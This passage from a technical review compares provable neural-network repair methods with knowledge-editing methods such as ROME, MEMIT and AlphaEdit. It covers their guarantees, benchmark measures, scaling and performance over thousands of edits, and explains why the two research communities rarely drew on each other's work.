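ROME uses gradient descent to find v\*, a vector that replaces the layer's output. The loss is the average of −log P(new object) over several versions of the prompt, each preceded by different random text, plus a term that penalizes changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a". No weights change during this step, and no solver checks whether v\* makes the new object the model's most likely output.

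The search can also stop early. For MEMIT, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives a limit of 25 steps and a cap on the size of the change relative to the original hidden state. If the best value lies beyond the cap, the target already falls short of it.

Even a perfect target value v\* applies only to the key k\*, which ROME averages over about 50 random prefixes. A real sentence produces a slightly different key and therefore a slightly different value. Later layers combine that value with the rest of the sentence, which may differ from the prompts used to find v\*. The model can therefore fail to give the intended answer even when Ŵk\* = v\* holds exactly.

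MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't satisfy even this equation exactly. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) proves that for a single fact and a single layer, these editors write only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the planned change. For MEMIT with no earlier edits, ρ = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the example, MEMIT's ρ is 1.25, so it writes 5/9 of the change and the first output reaches 1.56 instead of 2. AlphaEdit's ρ is 1, so it writes half. Across 500 facts from one dataset, the 95th percentile of ρ was 48.9 times the 5th, so a single setting for all facts can suit some and not others.

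Spreading the edit over several layers adds another error, because a change made at layer 4 has a different direction by the time it reaches layer 8. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, measured this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The cosine similarity between the intended and actual directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.34 for edits at layer 4, 0.54 at layer 6 and 0.72 at layer 7. These values are positive, so each layer still helps. The researchers suggest choosing the target at the first edited layer and running the model forward to obtain the others, which keeps the targets consistent.

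ROME does not guarantee in advance that an edit will work, and when an edit fails, it does not prove that the edit was impossible. These gaps seldom matter for a single edit. On 10,000 questions from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. The model's owner can also check an edit by running the edited model on the prompt.

### What each method guarantees

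The table compares the main repair methods with the editors. It includes UltraEdit (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a newer editor, and ASTRA, a repair method without a proof.

| Method | What the user specifies | What holds for any result | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled linear program | Allowed outputs on points, lines or flat polygons | Correct outputs on all of them | Smallest change to one layer |
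| REASSURE | Allowed outputs on linear regions | Correct outputs on each region, if all share one specification | Outputs on regions that don't touch a repaired one, if the patch is steep enough |
| APRNN | Allowed outputs on points or polytopes | Correct outputs on all of them | Small change in weights and outputs |
| PREPARED | Allowed outputs on boxes | Correct outputs on all of them | Small change in weights |
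| PRoViT | Classes of listed images | Correct class for every image | Scores of classes not in the list |
| ASTRA | A reference program for a prompt | Nothing | All but a few neurons |
| ROME | A new object for one fact | One layer maps one averaged key to one vector | Outputs on old keys, as closely as possible on average |
| MEMIT | New objects for many facts | Best least-squares compromise in each layer | Outputs on old keys, weighted by λ |
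| AlphaEdit | New objects for many facts | Edited layers change little on protected keys | Those outputs, and approximately those of earlier edits |
| UltraEdit | Questions with new answers | Nothing about the answers | No explicit list of old keys |

Provable repair guarantees the corrections, but its side effects usually have to be measured. AlphaEdit gives an approximate guarantee that existing knowledge stays the same, but does not guarantee that the model will output the new fact. A method could combine both guarantees in a network's last layer, where both conditions are linear, and FORGE's quadratic program comes close to this.

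Knowledge editing methods avoid the last layer, even though the mathematics is simplest near the output, because the new fact should also hold in other sentences. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different places in GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best to paraphrases when made near layer 18 of 48, at the last token of the subject. Edits at later tokens generalised poorly or affected other subjects, and edits to late attention layers made the model merely repeat the new object.

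### The measures on each side

Repair and editing researchers use similar measures under different names. Despite its name, *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a knowledge editor, which stores changes in a side memory. Its definitions of the editing measures are typical. After N edits, reliability is the share of edited prompts that produce the new answer, generalisation is the same share for rephrased prompts, and locality is the share of unrelated prompts whose answer is unchanged.

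Reliability in knowledge editing corresponds to efficacy in repair, but editing researchers often measure it more leniently. On CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, an edit succeeds if the new object is more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both. A model that has lost all knowledge of both objects would score about 50%, so a score near 50% can mean that the model is broken.

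The criterion for success can change the result a great deal. Meng and colleagues report that ROME succeeded on 96.4% of CounterFact paraphrases with GPT-2 XL. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 46.7% for the same editor, dataset and model. The unedited model scores 22.2% on the edited statements in the first paper and 0% in the second, so Chen and colleagues evidently count an edit as successful only if the model outputs the new object.

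Locality corresponds roughly to low drawdown, but it counts every changed answer instead of comparing two accuracies. CounterFact also has better test prompts than zsRE because they target the facts where side effects are most likely. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, its prompts cover the Louvre and other places in Paris, while the unrelated questions in zsRE can be about anything.

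AlphaEdit appears to do less damage when it is tested on unrelated questions than on neighbouring facts. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, accuracy on unrelated zsRE questions rose slightly, from 31.9% to 32.6%, but the score on CounterFact's neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Repair studies mostly use the easier kind of test, as the PRoViT experiments do with ordinary pictures.

Knowledge-editing researchers also measure the quality of the text a model writes, because efficacy alone can miss damage to the model. Fluency falls when the text becomes repetitive, and consistency is its similarity to reference articles. After GPT-J was fine-tuned on 10,000 facts, it scored 99.4% for efficacy, but its fluency fell from 622 to 294, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues call complete generation failure. An image classifier has no equivalent measures because it outputs only a list of scores.

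### Paraphrases and consequences

In repair, generalisation usually means that a fix also works on other inputs with the same kind of fault, while in knowledge editing it means that an edit also holds for other wordings of the same question.

No method guarantees that a repair holds for every paraphrase of an input. Region repair covers small numerical changes to the input, but replacing even one token moved the input far outside the regions covered by Uddin and colleagues' proofs. A user can add particular wordings to the specification, but this is still point repair, so the guarantee covers only the wordings listed.

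A change in one fact should also change whatever follows from it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model learns that the vaccine Kostaive prevents COVID-19 and that COVID-19 can cause respiratory failure. It should then be able to say that Kostaive prevents a disease that can cause respiratory failure. They tested such chains with a dataset called MQuAKE:

| Model | Unedited, chained questions | ROME, edited facts | ROME, chained questions | AlphaEdit, edited facts | AlphaEdit, chained questions |
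|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 25.1% | 89.6% | 22.9% | 95.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-J | 26.4% | 88.6% | 24.8% | 96.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.7% | 88.8% | 20.3% | 95.3% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.0% | 98.4% | 23.9% | 91.6% | 23.5% |

Both editors changed most of the facts, yet the models did no better on the chained questions than before editing. IBKE, the trained editor that Chen and colleagues propose, reached 48% to 56% on those questions. It reached 89% to 95% after training on some data from MQuAKE itself, so an editor seems able to learn to handle the consequences of an edit, at least for chains like those in the training data.

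Edits also fail to update simpler consequences. Meng and colleagues note that ROME stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from the statement that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits.

Repair researchers have rarely needed such a measure, because the label of one photograph implies little about the label of another. The mirror-image property of HCAS, which Fu and Li checked after their repairs, is an exception. Either group can write consequences into the specification when they are known in advance, but nobody can list all the consequences of a fact about the world.

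### Size, speed and hardware

The next table gives a large run of each method. For repair methods, it uses runs whose time is known.

| Method | Model and parameters | Corrections | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled linear program | SqueezeNet, 0.7 million | 752 photographs | 8.5 minutes for the best layer, ordinary processors |
| APRNN | VGG19, 144 million | 50 photographs | About an hour or less |
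| PREPARED | BERT, about 110 million | Small regions around 66 sentences | 16 minutes |
| PRoViT | ViT-L/32, about 300 million | 2,000 pictures | About 9 minutes or less |
| ProGrad | Qwen3-1.7B, 1.7 billion | Word scores for 200 sentences | 32 minutes |
| ASTRA | Models up to 9 billion | One program per copy of the model | 2.7 seconds on average |
| ROME | GPT-J, 6 billion | 10,000 facts, efficacy 50.2% | 12.3 hours, one 48 GB GPU |
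| MEMIT | GPT-J, 6 billion | 10,000 facts, efficacy 98.9% | 7.4 hours, one 48 GB GPU |
| MEMIT | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 10,000 facts, efficacy 97.2% | Two GPUs |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3, 8 billion | 2,000 facts, efficacy 98.9% | Little more time than MEMIT |
| UltraEdit | Models of about 7 billion | Up to 2 million facts | One 24 GB consumer GPU for a 7-billion model |

Provable repair is no slower per correction than knowledge editing. PRoViT needed at most 0.3 seconds per picture and the decoupled linear program 0.7 seconds per photograph, while MEMIT needed 2.7 seconds per fact on GPT-J. MEMIT's time depends on the set-up. *Joint Knowledge Editing* reports about nine hours for the same number of facts on GPT-J, but 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model at half precision. MEMIT spends most of its time searching for a target for each fact, and the original program ran these searches one at a time, although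 they are independent.

Repair and editing differ in the size of the models they can handle and in which layers they can change. The repair methods ProGrad and FORGE run on language models with up to 3 billion parameters, but only by changing the output layer. Repairing an earlier layer with guarantees requires accounting for all the layers after it, which can take a great deal of memory, as it did in APRNN's larger region repairs. Editing methods avoid this by ignoring the later layers once they have a target. Their update then needs only one matrix inverse per layer, and the size of that matrix depends on the layer's width, not on the number of layers above it.

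However, knowledge editing methods haven't moved to much larger models since MEMIT. Most tests from 2025 and 2026 use models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which are smaller than GPT-NeoX from 2022. The methods have instead progressed in the number of edits they can make.

### After thousands of edits

A deployed model would need corrections every week rather than in a single batch. ROME was not designed for repeated edits. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well for ten facts and began to fail at 32. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made 2,000 single edits in a row and found that models edited with ROME forgot almost three times as many of the earlier edited facts as those edited with MEMIT, although both methods increasingly damaged neighbouring facts.

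AlphaEdit uses a projection to address this problem. In tests by Fang and colleagues with 2,000 edits in batches of 100, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy on Llama 3, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The difference was much smaller on GPT-J, where AlphaEdit reached 99.8% and MEMIT 98.6%.

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these scores, then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact, in per cent.

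| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models score at about chance level. GPT-J later recovers to 97.8%, which is hard to explain if the collapse was real. Judging by the standard errors, each score appears to cover every edit made up to that point, so the final score would include the first 5,000 facts. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation, but the collapse could equally be one.

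Other evidence still points to serious damage. In the same study, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and the model also got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *MEMOIR* (2025) found that after 7,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's reliability was 2% and MEMIT's was 0%. These figures probably describe the same state as the 49% figure and are far lower because zsRE requires the model to produce the answer itself instead of comparing two objects.

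Suresh and Hariharan also found that models edited with AlphaEdit generated incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, although AlphaEdit's efficacy matched the results in the original paper. A fault in the text-generation program caused part of the problem. Correcting it restored the scores of the unedited models but not those of the edited ones, and the cause of the remaining incoherence is unclear.

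AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Efficacy on Gemma 2 reached only 45%, perhaps because AlphaEdit's formula does not account for that model's normalisation of each feed-forward network's output. The failure on Phi-3 is weaker evidence because that model scored 46% before any edit and may not have been running properly in the test.

Some newer editors last much longer. UltraEdit has no target values. For each new answer it records the input h to a weight matrix and the gradient v of the loss at its output, then subtracts a running average of each and divides by a running standard deviation. With the inputs stacked as rows of H and the scaled gradients as rows of V, the change is

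Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV.

This moves each output in a direction that should lower the loss but does not constrain its final value. Gu, Huang and colleagues report high accuracy after as many as 2 million edits. They also report that their method runs more than seven times as fast as the best earlier method and uses less than a quarter of the memory.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, traced this endurance to the running averages. UltraEdit and a similar editor collapsed within 20,000 edits when the averages were removed. With the averages in place, edits worked better when others had come before them, because the earlier edits had made the averages more accurate. They prove that successive changes then interfere less and less and stay bounded in size, provided that the gradients drift more and more slowly. They can't check that condition directly, though their estimates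 of the drift did settle down. The theorem covers the size and direction of the updates, so it doesn't show that any particular fact is retained.

Another option is to store edits outside the original weights, as GRACE does. In *MEMOIR*'s tests, GRACE still answered 99% of 15,000 edited questions correctly and left unrelated answers unchanged, but it handled only 28% of paraphrases. It resembles REASSURE in this respect. The editor that *MEMOIR* introduces did better overall. It answered 87% of the edited questions and 78% of the paraphrases correctly, and preserved 98% of the unrelated answers.

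Scores also depend on how closely a test resembles real use. *EtCon* (2025) evaluated editors under conditions meant to be realistic and averaged their scores for reliability, generalisation and locality. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best competing editor averaged between 12.5 and 21.1 out of 100 across three datasets. *EtCon*'s own method, which adds reinforcement learning after the edit, averaged between 44.2 and 56.8.

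Provable repair has no comparable record of long sequences of corrections. When a new error appears, the usual approach is to add it to the list and solve the whole problem again from the original weights, keeping every earlier correction as a constraint. This prevents forgetting as long as a solution exists and the solver can find it. The PRoViT experiments showed that memory limits the length of the list, and nobody has tried to make 10,000 corrections to a language model this way.

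## Why repair and editing researchers rarely used each other's work

Knowledge editing scales better and provable repair offers stronger guarantees, so the two groups could have learned from each other. Some researchers knew of the other group's work from the start, but until 2026 they mostly cited it without using it.

### Who cited whom

The two groups began with similar motivations and requirements. Sinitsin and colleagues (2020) and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) motivated their work with the same news story, about an arrest after Facebook mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them". Sinitsin and colleagues wanted an editor to be reliable, local and efficient, while Sotoudeh and Thakur wanted efficacy, generalisation, locality and efficiency. Both papers report drawdown, the accuracy a network loses on other inputs after it is changed.

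Sinitsin and colleagues even defined an edit as a constraint. If θ̂ stands for the changed weights and y\* for the desired label of input x, the edit must satisfy

maxᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, θ̂) − log p(y\* | x, θ̂) ≤ 0.

The inequality holds exactly when y\* is the most probable label, so it is a point repair specification in different notation. Their definition requires an editor to guarantee the inequality, which gradient descent can't do. With a limit of ten steps, gradient descent succeeded in 98.8% of edits to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

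They cite no work on repair or verification, and they call the problem new. This is weak evidence of a divide, because the first repair papers had only just appeared.

Sotoudeh and Thakur took one of their fine-tuning baselines from Sinitsin and colleagues and used the same collection of hard photographs. They did not test that group's own method, editable training, which prepares a network in advance so that later edits do less damage. They noted that it offers no guarantees, can't repair regions, and reduces to fine-tuning when the original training data is unavailable.

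The baseline they borrowed was also a weak form of editing. In Sinitsin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, editing one group of layers with RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight, did less than half as much damage as editing all the weights with plain gradient descent. RMSProp changed the error rate by 1.77 percentage points per edit, or by 0.86 if the network had first undergone editable training.

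Later in 2021, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues introduced MEND in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. MEND trains small networks to turn the gradient for one correction into a weight change. They cite Sotoudeh and Thakur's method but describe it as minimising the ℓ₂ norm, when it minimises the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ norm. Their experiments compare MEND with fine-tuning and two other editors, but not with any repair method.

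The papers that introduced ROME and MEMIT in 2022 cite no repair work, although both cite the editing method MEND and report tests of it. ROME's constrained update is based on the classical solution for least squares with equality constraints and on a 2020 method for editing image generators. Editing researchers therefore arrived at a constrained optimisation problem without drawing on repair research.

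*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) cites repair work by Sotoudeh and Thakur and by Fu and Li, as well as Reluplex. Its references seem to be listed in order of first citation, and these works fall among image datasets and papers on aircraft safety, so the survey probably covers repair as an application of editing, not as a source of methods. Its discussion of related fields covers machine unlearning, continual learning and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, but not program repair or formal verification. Yet Mazzia and colleagues call for "edit verification" to stop malicious edits, and for standard ways to certify edited models.

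Repair researchers continued to cite editable networks, as in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) and *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023). A later comparison of 16 methods by You and colleagues included editable training. Repair also attracted readers concerned with safety. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) has a separate section on repair that covers both point repair and the patches used by REASSURE.

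### From "repair" to "editing"

In 2023, Tao, Thakur and their colleagues presented APRNN at a programming-languages conference as "provable repair". For NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Tao and Thakur used "editing" instead. ML Anthology's index page *Thakur, Aditya V* lists their *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* for 2024 and *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* for 2025.

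The task in the 2024 paper was still provable repair, and the same group also used "repair" that year in the title of the PRoViT paper. Judging by the titles and venues, they probably chose "editing" for an audience that already used the term.

Even under the new name, Tao and Thakur compared their methods with earlier repair methods and various forms of training, not with knowledge editors. ML Anthology lists Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2019 paper on linear regions under NeurIPS, so the group had published there before it worked on repair. Different conferences and vocabulary made the work harder to find, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the MEND researchers did find it.

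### Reasons the researchers give

Mitchell and colleagues object that limiting the change in a network's weights doesn't always limit the change in its behaviour. They attribute this observation to earlier work on editing.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose an input reaches the last layer as h = (1, 2), and the correct class trails by 3. If only that class's weights may change, the smallest ℓ₂ change that produces a tie is

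(3 / ‖h‖²)h = 0.6 × (1, 2) = (0.6, 1.2).

For another input that arrives as (2, 1), the same change raises the class's score by 2.4, whether or not it should rise. For an input that arrives as (2, −1), the score does not change. The weight change is the same size in both cases, so its side effects can't be inferred from its size.

The objection is sound, and repairs to SqueezeNet's worst layer support it. But it concerns side effects and doesn't affect the guarantee that the network's outputs will be correct on the listed inputs. It also applies less to repairs that explicitly constrain the outputs that should stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues tried to limit changes in behaviour directly by penalising changes in the model's predictions on other text. On GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, this cut the rise in perplexity from 0.195 to 0.026 but lowered edit success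 from 55% to 40%.

In the STAR paper, Gu and colleagues distance their work from both repair and editing. They write that earlier network repair methods deal mainly with image classifiers and older sequence networks, and can't be used on language models because the structure and scale are different. They object that editing methods focus on knowledge and need training and an extra corpus that covers as much knowledge as possible.

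Their claim about repair is too strong, because last-layer inequalities don't depend on what the earlier layers compute. The complaint about the corpus applies to ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which use Wikipedia to estimate what an edit should leave unchanged. But the estimate describes the original model, so it can be reused for many edits. Some editors don't need a corpus at all. Mazzia and colleagues note that GRACE, from 2022, requires only examples of the edits themselves.

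*WARP* describes editors such as MEND, ROME and MEMIT as "heuristic in nature" and without formal guarantees of correctness. This description is fair if "correctness" refers to the model's final answer, though ROME's weight update is exact. The paper also criticises earlier provable methods for working only on the final layer or on small networks.

In the FORGE paper, Hsu and colleagues give a different reason. Editing methods need an old fact and a new one to replace it, but a toxic sentence has no single correct replacement. They add that researchers had tested constrained repair only on classification, where each input has one right answer. Their method later worked around both problems, so neither made it impossible to combine repair and editing.

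### Which explanation fits best

Editing researchers worked on much larger models than repair researchers did. Mitchell and colleagues edited a model with 11 billion parameters in the same year that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, which is about 15,000 times smaller. This difference explains why nobody ran decoupled repair on the hidden layers of a large transformer, but not why nobody compared the methods on smaller models. Mitchell and colleagues also edited a 110-million-parameter BERT model that classified statements as true or false. A linear program could have repaired the last layer of that classifier.

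The hardware differed too. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran their solver on ordinary processors, with up to 300 GB of memory, while Mitchell and colleagues designed MEND to work on a single graphics card. Computing gradients took much of the repair time on SqueezeNet, and Sotoudeh and Thakur expected graphics cards to help with that. But on the digit classifier, the solver took 624 of the 656 seconds needed to repair the second layer on 100 lines.

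The two fields' benchmarks diverged as editing researchers turned to language. Factual questions like those in zsRE can't be used to test the aircraft controllers and digit classifiers studied in repair research. Some overlap remained because both kinds of method suit text classification. Mitchell and colleagues also suggested using MEND to reduce toxic text, relabel classes of images and adjust a robot's control policy. Repair researchers later worked on toxic text and robot control.

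Like safety properties, a fact can be expressed as inequalities, at least for one wording of a question with a one-token answer: "Seattle" must score higher than every other token. Sinitsin and colleagues even stated an edit to a translation model this way, by requiring the desired translation to be more probable than any alternative. In training, they approximated this with 32 alternatives. A fact's paraphrases and consequences are harder to cover with inequalities because nobody can list them all.

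The best explanation is that each group measured success in a way that made the other's main strength seem unimportant. When Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned a single layer and the network still got some of the listed inputs wrong, they called the method "not a valid repair algorithm", despite its low drawdown. An editing method that misses a few facts fails the same test. Editing researchers mainly wanted corrections to carry over to new wordings. A proof about one prompt doesn't cover those, and ROME already rarely failed on the prompt being edited.

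This explanation is an inference, since no researcher states it. But unlike model size or hardware, it can account for the missing comparisons on models that both groups could handle.

### What each group missed

Editing researchers missed the benefit of solving for many corrections together. Mitchell and colleagues calculated a separate weight change for each edit and added the changes together. On a language model with 139 million parameters, their edit success fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous edits. With the editable networks method, it fell from 99% to 11%. These scores include rephrased questions, so the losses may not all come from conflicts between edits.

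Sotoudeh and Thakur put up to 752 corrections into one linear program, which the solver had to satisfy all at once. MEMIT introduced joint solving to large-scale editing a year later, but it used least squares instead of hard constraints.

Repair researchers missed the idea of preparing a network for later correction. Sinitsin and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 with the hard photographs that Sotoudeh and Thakur later used. Correcting one photograph changed the error rate on 50,000 ordinary images by an average of 4.54 percentage points in the unprepared network and 0.15 points after their best preparation. The preparation took less than 48 hours on one graphics card and did not reduce the network's ordinary accuracy. Each later edit took under 150 milliseconds.

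Those figures are for single corrections, and the preparation needs training data, which an owner may no longer have. The preparation might still have helped a solver find less damaging repairs. In a related approach, *WARP* first fine-tunes the network briefly so that the gap between class scores becomes more sensitive to changes in the layer the solver will repair. This is meant to make a solution easier to find, whereas editable training also aims to limit side effects.

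Repair researchers could also have borrowed ROME's objective, which is to minimise the change in a layer's outputs on typical inputs. This objective is quadratic and convex, so a solver could minimise it under the linear inequalities of a last-layer repair. The repaired network would still be provably correct on the listed inputs, and the side effects might be smaller.

### How far the 2026 work changes this

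*WARP* discusses earlier work on both repair and editing, but its experiments compare its method only with forms of fine-tuning. In *FORGE*, the same six researchers, Hsu and colleagues, went further by testing a quadratic program and an editor based on AlphaEdit under the same conditions. Gu and colleagues also compared ASTRA directly with AlphaEdit.

These experiments show that researchers can test repair and editing on the same task, and that neither always performs better. But FORGE uses the two editors as alternatives, so no single correction has both the solver's certificate and AlphaEdit's protection of existing knowledge. Both comparisons also come from researchers who describe their work as repair.
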